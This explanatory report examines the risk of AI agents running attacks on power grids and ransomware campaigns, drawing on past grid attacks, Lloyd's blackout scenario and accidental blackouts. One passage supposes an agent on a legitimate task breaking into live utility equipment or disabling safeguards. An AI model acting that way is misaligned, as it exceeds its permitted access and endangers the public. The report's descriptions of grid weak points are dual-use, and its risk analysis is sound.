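# AI-Run Cyberattacks on Power Grids and AI-Run Ransomware

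## How power grids, ransomware and AI agents work

AI-run cyberattacks are cyberattacks in which an AI agent does much of the work that skilled people used to do. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software tools so that it can act as well as write. In the first of the two main scenarios, an agent gets into the control systems of an electricity network and helps switch off enough equipment to black out a region. In the second, an agent breaks into the computers of a company or hospital, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands money. People have carried out both kinds of attack without AI, so the open question is how much of the work an agent can take over. Analysts class the worst versions as extreme-tail harms, which are very unlikely in any given year but large enough to add substantially to the total expected loss.

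### Keeping a grid in balance

Power plants generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage to 230,000 or more for long-distance transmission, because high voltage loses less energy as heat in the wires. Substations near the customers lower it again for distribution to homes and businesses. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout in Ontario and the north-eastern United States, describes the North American system as one large machine. The machine has many owners, and Robert Knake, in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a 2017 memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, counted 3,300 utilities in the United States, with 55,000 substations and 200,000 miles of high-voltage line.

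North America has three separate power grids: one in the east, one in the west and one covering most of Texas. Only a few direct-current links join them. Inside each grid all the generators turn in step, and a disturbance in one state can reach another within seconds. The 2003 blackout stayed inside the eastern grid.

Power grids are hard to run for two physical reasons. They store little electricity, so plants must produce it at the instant customers use it. Operators also cannot choose which line the electricity takes. Current divides among all the available paths, with more of it taking the paths of lower impedance (opposition to the flow). When one line goes out of service, its share of the current moves to the others at once, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

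A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Alternating current reverses direction in a regular cycle, 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe, and the big generators spin in time with it. If customers draw more power than the plants are producing, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up and it rises. The frequency changes slightly all day as people switch things on and off. Large changes can shake turbine blades until they break, so when the frequency drops too far, equipment automatically cuts off whole blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest, which is called load shedding.

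Grid operators must also balance reactive power, the energy that builds up electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and power lines. Voltage falls when there is too little reactive power and rises when there is too much. Reactive power travels only short distances on heavily loaded lines, so a region must correct its voltage with nearby equipment.

Grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator at any moment. After such a loss, operators have 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another. The rule suits failures caused by lightning and worn-out parts, which mostly happen one at a time. It does not cover the simultaneous loss of several lines or generators, which an attacker can try to cause.

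### How protection can spread a blackout

A protective relay monitors a line or a generator and disconnects it when current, voltage or frequency goes outside safe limits. Without relays, a tree touching a wire could destroy equipment that takes months to replace. The most common type on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z drops sharply and the relay opens the circuit breakers.

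Other things also make Z drop. Suppose the voltage on a healthy line sinks to 80 percent of normal while its current doubles because it has taken over the load of lines that failed elsewhere. Its apparent impedance is then 40 percent of the usual figure, and the relay acts on that figure alone. Engineers reduce the risk of a mistaken trip by giving each relay several zones. The nearest zone covers about 80 percent of the line and trips with no delay. The farthest, zone 3, reaches well past the end of the line and acts more slowly, as a backup in case another relay fails. This long reach makes zone 3 the most likely to trip by mistake during a distant overload.

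On 14 August 2003, power lines in north-eastern Ohio had been failing for an hour, some after sagging into trees, when a zone 3 relay disconnected a major line called Sammis-Star at 16:05:57. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage but had no short circuit, and according to the Task Force the relay "operated as it was designed to do". The power moved to other lines, relays on those lines tripped in turn, and generators disconnected to avoid damage from the power swings. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

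This is a cascading blackout, in which each disconnection overloads or unbalances what is still connected. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it is under way because it moves faster than operators can react. This one stopped because the swings weakened with distance, denser and higher-voltage networks to the south absorbed them, and some areas that had split off had enough generation, with the help of automatic load shedding, to stabilize on their own. Most of New England kept its power. A cascade can start from only a few failures, but they have to happen at a time and place where the grid has little slack.

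Load shedding does not help against every kind of cascade. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after excessive voltage caused a run of disconnections. As in the Ohio case, nobody had attacked the grid. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, puts the first large loss, 355 megawatts around Granada, at 12:32:57. Generators that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and tripped more of them. Within 24 seconds of the Granada loss, the peninsula had separated from the French and Moroccan grids. Automatic load shedding worked but could not save the system, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage further. The blackout is a less clear example than the Ohio one because many of the generators' protection settings departed from the rules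 or did not suit the grid's needs.

### Office networks and control networks

Many of the devices that monitor and switch a power grid are now small computers, so a hacker may be able to reach them. They are part of an organisation's operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. OT includes the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. Information technology (IT) covers the office systems, including email, files, accounts and databases.

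The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives office equipment a lifetime of three to five years and OT 10 to 15, sometimes more than 20. An office can restart a server at short notice, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Plant staff and the vendor must also test each software update before it is installed, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer. Some control devices lack the memory for security software or run systems that their makers no longer support. Office security puts keeping data confidential first, while OT security puts safety first and keeping the process running second.

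According to Knake, a control device usually does one job and exchanges routine messages with a handful of others, which should help defenders notice strange behaviour. But he found that utilities often lacked the tools to do so.

Because OT is so hard to repair from within, much depends on keeping attackers out of it. Most intruders can get a foothold in the office network, where staff open attachments and log in from home. If nothing connects that network to the control network, an attacker can't use a stolen office password to operate breakers. This complete separation, called an air gap, was the traditional defense, but NIST warns that air gaps are no longer enough because companies keep connecting the two networks.

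Some connections to the control network are obvious, such as the remote access that equipment vendors use for maintenance, or data links to neighbouring utilities. *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued with partners in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, lists less obvious ones. The control and office networks may share a login directory, a backup service, a clock signal or the physical servers on which their programs run. A control network that checks its passwords against the office directory still depends on the office network, even if a diagram shows the two as separate. The guidance therefore recommends physical separation, which means that the networks share no active equipment, and isolation, which means that the operator can cut the remaining links in a crisis and keep delivering power.

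When a company cuts these connections, its staff must do by hand what computers did for them, and the automatic exchange of data with neighbours and dispatchers stops. A company with sites scattered across a state may have to send its control traffic over a telephone carrier's network, and the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that such a company may be unable to isolate every site fully.

Knake judged that a serious attack on the US grid would take months of planning and a team with a broad range of expertise, because the attackers have to get through the office network, understand the particular control system behind it and work out how to disable it. He concluded that states were the main threat, that terrorists were an unlikely one and that criminal groups could become one later. His reasoning assumes that the necessary expertise is scarce and comes from people, so an AI agent matters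 to the grid scenario to the extent that it can supply that expertise.

### Ransomware as a business

Ransomware is malicious software that makes a victim's data unusable until the victim pays. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, traces its successful formula to CryptoLocker, a 2013 program that combined cryptocurrency payment with public-key encryption, in which one key scrambles the files and a different key, held by the criminals, restores them. Gangs later moved from single computers to whole organisations, which could pay more. The harm can extend well beyond money. After an attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021, surgeons in some cases went looking for patients who had already had their operations.

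As companies got better at restoring data from backups, criminals began stealing a copy before encrypting the original. They could then charge for restoring the data and again for not publishing it, a practice known as double extortion. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, reports that many victims are more willing to pay to keep data from being published than to get it back. Some groups now steal data without encrypting it.

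A single gang rarely carries out one of these crimes from start to finish. In ransomware as a service, developers write the malicious software and run a platform that affiliates use to attack. A full platform also offers storage for stolen data, a website for leaking it, negotiators and help with laundering the payment. Affiliates may break into company networks themselves or buy access from brokers. Criminals usually gather access in bulk, wherever they find weak passwords or unpatched machines, and only then choose victims that look able to pay. Few of those victims do pay, so criminals have to attack many organisations to make money.

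Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Some are open to almost anybody. LockBit, a well-known platform, sold access to its newest version for a little over 400 euros. Others recruit only skilled affiliates they trust. Closed groups write their own software, run their own servers and do their own break-ins. They are usually the most capable, and investigators find them harder to identify because they leave fewer traces with other criminals.

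Writing the encryption software still takes skilled people, but a developer can write it once and rent it out many times, and leaked code from older ransomware brands is easy to find. Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about takes rare and expensive skill, but most gangs manage without it. The NCSC and National Crime Agency observe that a working exploit for a newly patched flaw usually reaches criminal forums in less than a week, while many organisations take months to install the patch.

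A ransomware platform cannot fully package the work inside a victim's network, because that work is different every time. Someone has to find the valuable data, reach it unnoticed and decide what it is worth. Europol reports that Qilin, the dominant brand of 2025, leaves 80 to 85 percent of each ransom to its affiliates, who do the break-ins. That share is among the highest on the market. It partly reflects competition for recruits, and affiliates also bear costs and risks. Even so, such a large share suggests that people who can do the break-ins are probably scarce.

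Analyzing stolen data also takes skill. In August 2025, a group called DragonForce began selling affiliates an analysis of the data they had stolen, along with draft letters and telephone scripts for pressuring the victim. The fee could exceed a fifth of the ransom. Language models routinely sort through documents and draft letters.

### What an AI agent is, and how much of an attack it can run

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model in a loop with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model receives a goal and writes an instruction. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next instruction. The loop continues until the model marks the goal as reached or something else stops it. A developer can also run many agents side by side and have one assign tasks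 to the others.

Unlike AI agents, older automated attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya followed instructions that their creators had fixed in advance. These two malicious programs spread from network to network in 2017 with nobody guiding them, and did great damage. An agent can work on a system its user has never seen, and when a step fails, it can read the error message and try something else. It can also misread the message, and an early mistake in a long task may spoil everything that follows.

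AI involvement in an attack has three levels. In an AI-assisted attack, a person runs the attack and uses a model for parts of it, such as writing a convincing email in a foreign language, fixing a faulty script or explaining an unfamiliar manual. In an AI-orchestrated attack, people choose the target and the aim, while an agent plans and performs most of the steps, perhaps pausing for approval at a few. In an autonomous attack, the agent carries out every step, from breaking in to causing the intended effect, without human direction once it starts. Writing about online fraud in spring 2026, Europol placed most criminal use of AI at the level of assistance, with models helping to write code and conversation scripts, and called agentic AI a still-developing driver of crime.

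Real cases can fall between these degrees. Whether the attack would have continued if its human operator had walked away is a better test than the share of the work the machine did. If an agent typed nine of every ten commands but a person made the one decision on which the rest depended, the attack was orchestrated at most. A more autonomous attack is not necessarily more dangerous, since a government team with AI assistance could do far more harm to a grid than a fully autonomous agent released by an amateur.

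Ransomware gangs make money by attacking many victims, so even an AI agent that still needs supervision could be profitable if it let one person handle many break-ins at once. Volume helps less in a blackout attack, because the attacker needs correct knowledge of particular equipment and a wrong guess may alert the defenders.

The three degrees describe how much the AI does, not who intended the attack. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses an agent to cause it, however little they supervise the agent. In unordered action, someone gives an agent a legitimate task, and the agent breaks into a system or disables a safeguard, either to complete the task or to pursue an aim nobody gave it. For example, an agent told to test a copy of a utility's software might find a route to the live equipment and use it.

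Attacks that a person orders and attacks that an AI agent starts on its own require different defences. When a criminal orders an attack, the AI company can refuse the requests or close the account, and police can look for the criminal. These measures do little when nobody ordered the attack, because the user asked for nothing wrong. Safety then depends on how the developer trained the agent and what the operator allowed it to reach. Deterrence is also weaker against these attacks. Knake wanted the United States to discourage attacks on its grid by showing that it could trace them and would respond. That approach assumes the attacker is a government with something to lose, but an attack nobody ordered may trace back only to a company that gave its agent too much access.

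## Cyberattacks on power systems carried out by people

The best-documented blackouts caused by hackers took place in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. Both lasted only hours, and later accounts often mix up their figures. Elsewhere, attackers have damaged grid equipment without cutting the power, or have stayed hidden in utilities' networks for years. AI is not known to have played a part in any of these attacks, except in Poland, where it probably played a minor one. The attacks therefore give a baseline for what people can do to a grid without AI.

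### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The number of people affected was probably higher, because one customer can be a whole household. The companies believed the attackers had obtained staff logins in advance. Several attackers then operated the circuit breakers remotely, using the companies' own remote-access tools or control software. The US investigators relied on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not examine the technical evidence themselves.

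The attackers caused the blackout by using the companies' control software as a dispatcher would. Some early reports blamed BlackEnergy, malicious software that investigators found in the companies' networks. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains that BlackEnergy had no components that could cause an outage. (E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and SANS is a training institute.) The attackers may have spent six months or more studying the networks first, and E-ISAC and SANS considered this long preparation a greater strength than any of the attackers' tools.

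The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. They erased computers, ruined communication devices at substations, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage. The companies got around the damage by switching to manual operation. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, and SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* puts the longest outages at up to six hours. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached only a small share of the country's consumers. The companies took longer to recover and were still running under constraints two months later.

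### Ukraine, December 2016

A year later, attackers struck the transmission grid. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, control equipment at one high-voltage substation outside Kyiv went offline. Part of the city lost power until 1:05 a.m., according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). The head of Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, put the loss at 200 megawatts, about a fifth of Kyiv's nighttime use. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* reports that his engineers switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes.

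Estimates of how many people lost power vary. A University of Plymouth blog gives 100,000 to 200,000, while Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian state-connected hacker group Sandworm takes offline Ukraine's energy grid* gives 700,000. The megawatt figure is more reliable because it comes from the company that lost the load. The often-repeated figure of 225,000 customers is for the 2015 attack.

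In 2016 the attackers seem to have had a program operate the breakers. The program, known as Industroyer or Crashoverride, could send commands to substation equipment at a preset time. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, published analyses of it in June 2017. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* states that the program caused the blackout, while ESET thought this highly probable. E-ISAC and SANS's *Modular ICS Malware* (2017) rates the link only as "possibly true", since Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding the program in its network. American prosecutors later agreed with Dragos. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, which announced an indictment in 2020, lists Industroyer among the malware used against Ukraine's grid. It blames both the 2015 and the 2016 attacks on officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call this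 unit Sandworm.

The attackers probably wanted Industroyer to do much more. It included a tool for disabling protective relays, and in a later analysis for Dragos, Joe Slowik argued that the blackout was only the first stage. He thought the attackers expected engineers to restore power quickly while the relays were disabled. A surge could then have damaged transmission equipment, and the outage might have lasted months. But the relay tool failed because of coding errors, as SecurityWeek reports, and the attackers gained control of fewer systems than the hundreds they had targeted. Slowik accepted that other safeguards might have protected the equipment even if the code had worked.

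Slowik inferred this aim from the design of the attack. In 2017 Dragos had suggested that the attack might be a test or a demonstration, and SANS found that plausible. The attackers may have been capable of more than they did if this was a test, but if it was failed sabotage, the engineering was harder than a well-resourced military unit had expected. The attempt to reach hundreds of systems fits sabotage better. Either way, the automated attack caused a shorter outage than attackers working manually had caused a year earlier. Industroyer followed fixed instructions and could not adapt when a step failed.

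In April 2022, Ukrainian officials said they had stopped a Sandworm attack that used a newer version of Industroyer. The security company Mandiant reported in 2023 that the group had caused another blackout in October 2022, during a wave of Russian missile strikes, but did not say how long it lasted or how many people lost power.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They disabled controllers and communication devices at the farms, and grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, Poland's grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the heat plant, security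 software blocked a program meant to destroy data.

A smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, came closer to serious disruption. Attackers shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system and locked the controllers with new passwords. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to a private mobile-data network that connects energy sites to their grid operator. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the energy industry had treated such networks as closed.

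Officials disagreed about how close Poland came to a blackout. One senior minister said it came "very close", while Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system had never been at risk. The UK government's July 2026 press release, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska's report gives nearly half a million as the number of heat customers. The report's finding about the wind and solar farms also supports Tusk's account, at least for electricity, though losing heat in a snowstorm would still have been dangerous.

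Investigators also disagreed about who was responsible. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska instead matched the attackers' servers and routers to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service, though it could not rule out that Sandworm took part. In July 2026 Britain and the EU blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The Kremlin denies carrying out cyberattacks, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

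AI may have played a small part in the attacks in Poland. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of the data-wiping script that the attackers ran at the manufacturing company. The script contained nonsensical comments, and a shortcut apparently meant to destroy files faster made the job slower. Even if so, AI only assisted the attackers, and they did not use the script at any of the energy sites.

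The attackers seem to have automated part of the work at the farms, but not very flexibly. When the attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the others in that part of the network. Dragos describes the campaign as the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered generating sites. Such sites are often set up alike, so a method that works at one may work at many others. According to Dragos, the attackers would have needed to know more about each site or reach many more sites at once to affect the power supply.

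### Access and tools held in reserve

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese state. China denies any involvement. In February 2024 American and allied security agencies reported that the group had broken into the office networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. It used stolen logins and administration tools already on its victims' networks, which made its activity hard to distinguish from that of staff. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt physical equipment during a crisis or war.

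Volt Typhoon is not known to have caused a blackout. It may never have got far enough into the control networks to cause one, or China may be saving the access for later. Governments have reasons to hold back even when they can do damage, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

In April 2022, US agencies and security companies disclosed a set of attack tools called Pipedream. Its makers, who researchers believe work for a government, designed it to take over PLCs and other devices used in many industries, whereas Industroyer was built mainly for electricity substations. Investigators found Pipedream before anyone is known to have used it for sabotage, so they can't say how well it would have worked. Industroyer had coding errors, and Pipedream could also fail on live equipment even if it works in a laboratory.

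### Harm through office systems

Ransomware can halt an energy company's operations without infecting its control systems. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its office computers and shut down its pipeline in case the attack spread. The pipeline carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and it stayed shut for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many filling stations ran dry. The FBI blamed DarkSide, a criminal ransomware group. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half of it.

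The Colonial shutdown lasted far longer than either of the Ukrainian blackouts. The criminals did not need to know anything about pumps or valves, because the pipeline's owner decided to shut it down. A grid operator has a stronger reason than Colonial did to keep running, by hand if necessary. Fuel depots and car tanks hold reserves that can cover a short stoppage, but a grid operator that switched off its lines as a precaution would black out its customers at once.

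The most expensive cyberattack on record, NotPetya, was not aimed at a power grid either. In June 2017 Sandworm released the malware through an update to Ukrainian tax software, and within hours it had spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of its computer network. According to the US Department of Justice, just three of the victims lost nearly $1 billion. The commonly cited total of about $10 billion is a rough White House estimate.

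NotPetya did so much damage because it reached companies its makers may not have meant to hit. Most of the loss came from ordinary office computers failing in thousands of places at once.

### What the record leaves out

Attackers have broken into energy companies' systems far more often than they have cut off power. In the 2015 campaign, intruders got into three other Ukrainian organisations without disrupting their operations. When attacks did cause outages, power returned within hours, largely because the lines and transformers still worked and engineers could restore power manually. This required staff who knew how to run the system without its computers, and a utility with fewer of them might take longer.

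The public record is almost certainly missing some attacks. The smaller Polish heat plant was undergoing maintenance on the day it was attacked, so the company assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it took more than three months to work out what had happened. The attackers had wiped or damaged the devices they used to get in, but one router's older software kept its event log even after a factory reset. Without that log and the other attacks, the shutdown might still be blamed on a contractor.

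Reports can also overstate an attack. Security companies sell protection against these attacks, and governments may want to make an enemy look reckless, so both have reasons to say that an intrusion nearly caused a disaster. The British statement about Poland shows how easily a figure for heat can be misreported as one for electricity.

The known blackouts are also too few and too similar to support an estimate of what a criminal gang could do to a grid, or what a government would do in a war with a larger power. All the ones described here happened in Ukraine, and investigators blamed them on the same Russian unit.

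Even a complete record of past attacks would be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose hackers had a 10 percent chance each year of causing a blackout that lasted for weeks. If the years were independent, the chance of seeing no such blackout in the eleven years from 2015 to 2025 would be 0.9^11, or about 31 percent. Eleven years without a disaster would therefore not be enough to rule out even this alarming level of risk.

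## Experiments, simulations and accidental blackouts

Laboratory tests, computer models and accidental blackouts give some idea of how much worse a grid attack could be than those recorded so far. In a cascading blackout, protective relays disconnect lines and generators before they are damaged, and operators can usually restore most of the power within about a day. But if generators or large transformers break, the outage can last much longer, because manufacturers build many of them to order and take months or more to deliver replacements. To black out a region for weeks, an attacker would have to break a lot of equipment or give operators a reason to leave undamaged equipment switched off.

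### Breaking a generator

In 2007 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, showed in its Aurora test that commands sent to a generator's controls could wreck it. A generator has to turn in step with the grid. If it suddenly loses its connection, it has nothing to push against and speeds up. If it reconnects while out of step, the grid forces it back into step within a fraction of a second, and the shaft, couplings and bearings take the force. The laboratory disconnected and reconnected the generator in this way several times in less than a minute, damaging it beyond repair.

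The engineers had switched off the generator's protection beforehand. *Business Blackout* (2015), a study by the University of Cambridge and the London insurance market Lloyd's, describes an imaginary attack on the grid. It explains that protective relays, if they work, disconnect the generator, which stops supplying power but survives. Severe damage follows only if the relays fail or someone has tampered with them. A real attacker would therefore have to disable the relays first, without the plant's staff noticing. Industroyer's tool for disabling relays, which Sandworm used in Ukraine in 2016, failed because of coding errors.

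Experts disagree about how well the relays protect generators. The industrial security company Dragos doubts that an Aurora attack would work outside a carefully controlled test. It considers subtler tampering with circuit breakers a more realistic danger, though still difficult to carry out. But the engineer Mark Zeller concluded in a 2011 study, quoted by Lloyd's, that standard generator protection could not stop a well-executed Aurora attack. Utilities have since had years to install better protection. Lloyd's assumed for its scenario that 10 percent of generators were still vulnerable in 2015, but this was a guess.

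The Aurora test proved that an attack can damage one fairly small diesel generator. Nobody has publicly shown that the same attack would work on the much larger generators in a power station, or on dozens of them at once. Lloyd's expected that engineers could eventually repair most generators damaged this way.

Large machines can destroy themselves without any help from hackers. In August 2009, a turbine at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia tore loose from its mountings. The accident killed 75 people and damaged nine of the plant's ten generating units, and rebuilding took years. The bolts holding the turbine's cover had worn out, and the operators kept running the machine anyway.

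### The 2019 oscillation

A fault at one plant can also disturb a whole grid without breaking anything. Every large grid has natural rhythms in which generators in one region speed up very slightly while those in another slow down, and then the reverse. In the eastern US grid, one of these swings takes about four seconds.

In January 2019 faulty equipment at a power plant in Florida made a steam valve open and shut every four seconds. The plant's output rose and fell at almost exactly the grid's natural rhythm, so the swings grew, as a child on a swing goes higher with well-timed pushes. Power flows wavered across the entire eastern grid, as far away as North Dakota, for 18 minutes. A similar fault in Alberta in November 2005 started with swings of 20 megawatts, which reached 200 megawatts on the lines between Oregon and California, 1,100 miles away.

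Neither event was an attack, and neither caused a blackout or much damage. They are worrying because a small fault had effects a continent away, and that distance makes the source of an oscillation hard to find. But the eastern grid withstood 18 minutes of oscillation. A deliberate one would have to be stronger or last longer to do serious harm, and no attempt is on public record. However, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the European grid operators' summary of their investigation, lists oscillations among several interacting causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

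### Lloyd's "Business Blackout"

The best-known estimate of the cost of a long blackout comes from a Lloyd's scenario, written to help insurers prepare for a very large cyberattack. The report describes the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction. It draws on discussions of possible plots with 30 specialists, including people from power companies and government. It rates the scenario as improbable but technically possible, and at least as likely as the one-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to survive.

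In the story, an unidentified group hires hackers, who spend months installing malware in the control rooms of power plants in the north-eastern United States. They get into more than 100 sites, but at 57 percent of the control rooms the protective relays prevent any damage. One day in July, the malware wrecks 50 generators in quick succession, setting some on fire. The sudden loss of supply starts a cascade that blacks out 15 states and Washington, DC, an area with 93 million people and 32 percent of the country's economic output.

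Lloyd's chose 50 generators based on the region's demand. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), the study's technical appendix, puts the highest hourly demand in the two affected reliability regions at 194,000 megawatts in July 2014. According to the appendix, the grid would absorb a small loss by drawing on reserves and neighbouring regions, but a sudden loss of about a tenth of supply at peak demand could start a cascade. The study set the threshold at 18,000 megawatts, an average of 360 for each of the 50 generators.

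They then worked out three versions of the scenario:

| | Standard | Slower recovery | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90 percent have power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average days without power per resident | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Direct losses to business | $60.9 billion | $130.2 billion | $222.8 billion |
| Losses to the US economy over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |

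The direct losses are sales that businesses lose while the power is off. The five-year figures also cover the wider effects on the economy. To estimate these, Lloyd's assumed that the affected states would export nothing during the outage, and that their consumer spending and labour productivity would fall by half.

Dividing the direct losses by the average days without power gives about $16.1 billion a day in all three versions. The number of wrecked generators affects the losses only by changing how long the outage lasts. The first two versions both have 50 wrecked generators, yet the second costs more than twice as much because it assumes a slower recovery. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the assumed restoration times.

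Lloyd's drew partly on a database of American power cuts from 2002 to 2014 to judge how long outages can last. Some of the database's entries are impossible. One lists thunderstorms in July 2012 as cutting off 153 million customers in a single reliability region, although only 93 million people live in that region and the next one combined. It also lists a loss of 330,000 megawatts, far more than the two regions ever use. Because of these errors, the appendix's estimates of how much capacity a rare event could knock out are unreliable.

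The recorded durations are easier to believe, but most of the longest outages in the database followed storms or fires. Hurricane Ike, for example, caused a 19-day outage in Texas in 2008. A hurricane brings down poles and wires in thousands of places, and crews have to rebuild them one by one, whereas in the Lloyd's scenario the wires are intact.

### How quickly the power would return

In the standard version of the scenario, about half of the affected area has power again after three days, and parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Losing a tenth of the region's generating capacity does not explain such a slow recovery. A cascade would also shut down nearly all the other plants, but it would not damage them, so they could restart. Wind and solar farms, hydroelectric plants and most gas turbines can restart within hours. Coal and other steam plants may need most of a day. With nine-tenths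 of capacity intact, operators could probably serve most customers within about a day, then use reserves, imports and rotating power cuts to cover the shortfall at peak hours.

By this reasoning, 50 generators are too few. Half of peak demand in the two regions is 97,000 megawatts. To keep that much demand unmet through lost generation alone, an attacker would have to wreck about 270 generators of the scenario's average size.

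The objection also lowers the estimated losses. Suppose everyone in the region lost power for a day, and a tenth of them then stayed without it for three more weeks. The average resident would be without power for 1 + (0.1 × 21) = 3.1 days. At Lloyd's rate of $16.1 billion a day, the direct losses would be about $50 billion, compared with $130 billion in the middle version. Even $50 billion is probably too high, since it assumes the region has no spare capacity and demand stays at its July peak day and night.

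Spare capacity varies a good deal, and there would be less of it during an attack on the hottest day of the year. NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grids, has warned that several regions could run short of power in extreme conditions even without an attack. Importing power helps less if neighbouring regions are having the same heatwave.

Restarting a dead grid is also difficult, because most power plants need electricity to start up. Operators have to begin with a few plants that can start on their own, known as black-start plants. Each one powers a small island of the network, and operators then join the islands, matching supply and demand at every step.

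Spain and Portugal had to do this on 28 April 2025, in what ENTSO-E calls the most severe blackout on the European power system in more than 20 years. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, which was all the power they were using. Power Peak Digest, another trade publication, reports that some of the first black-start attempts failed and that certain lines kept disconnecting. By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, Spain had eight islands running. Hydroelectric plants and the lines to France and Morocco helped, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the EU agency for energy regulators.

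Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22, about 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's was back at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00, less than 19 hours after the blackout began.

The 2003 blackout in North America took longer to fix. The Task Force reported that some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and that parts of Ontario had rotating power cuts for more than a week. The cascade had done little lasting damage, so a day is a reasonable estimate of restoration time for most customers, but not all. The Task Force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. That is roughly what Lloyd's daily rate would give for a blackout of that size, and a small fraction of any total in the scenario.

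These accidents are an imperfect test because Spain and Portugal did not have 50 burnt-out generators, and nobody was interfering with the recovery. In the Lloyd's scenario, the outage lasts largely because companies do not know what destroyed the generators and are afraid to reconnect. They would rather lose another week of revenue than a generator. Even after engineers work out how the damage happened, they cannot yet tell which plants are still infected.

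Companies have behaved like this before. Colonial Pipeline stopped its fuel deliveries in 2021 even though the ransomware was only in its office computers. If a second wave of damage struck while the power was coming back, grid operators would have much stronger reason to be cautious than Colonial did.

But operators have also reconnected grids without knowing what went wrong. Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart restored their grids overnight, almost eleven months before ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published its final account of the causes. The Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015 also restored power within hours, though they knew intruders had been operating their breakers. A blackout quickly threatens water supplies and hospitals, so operators would be under intense pressure to reconnect.

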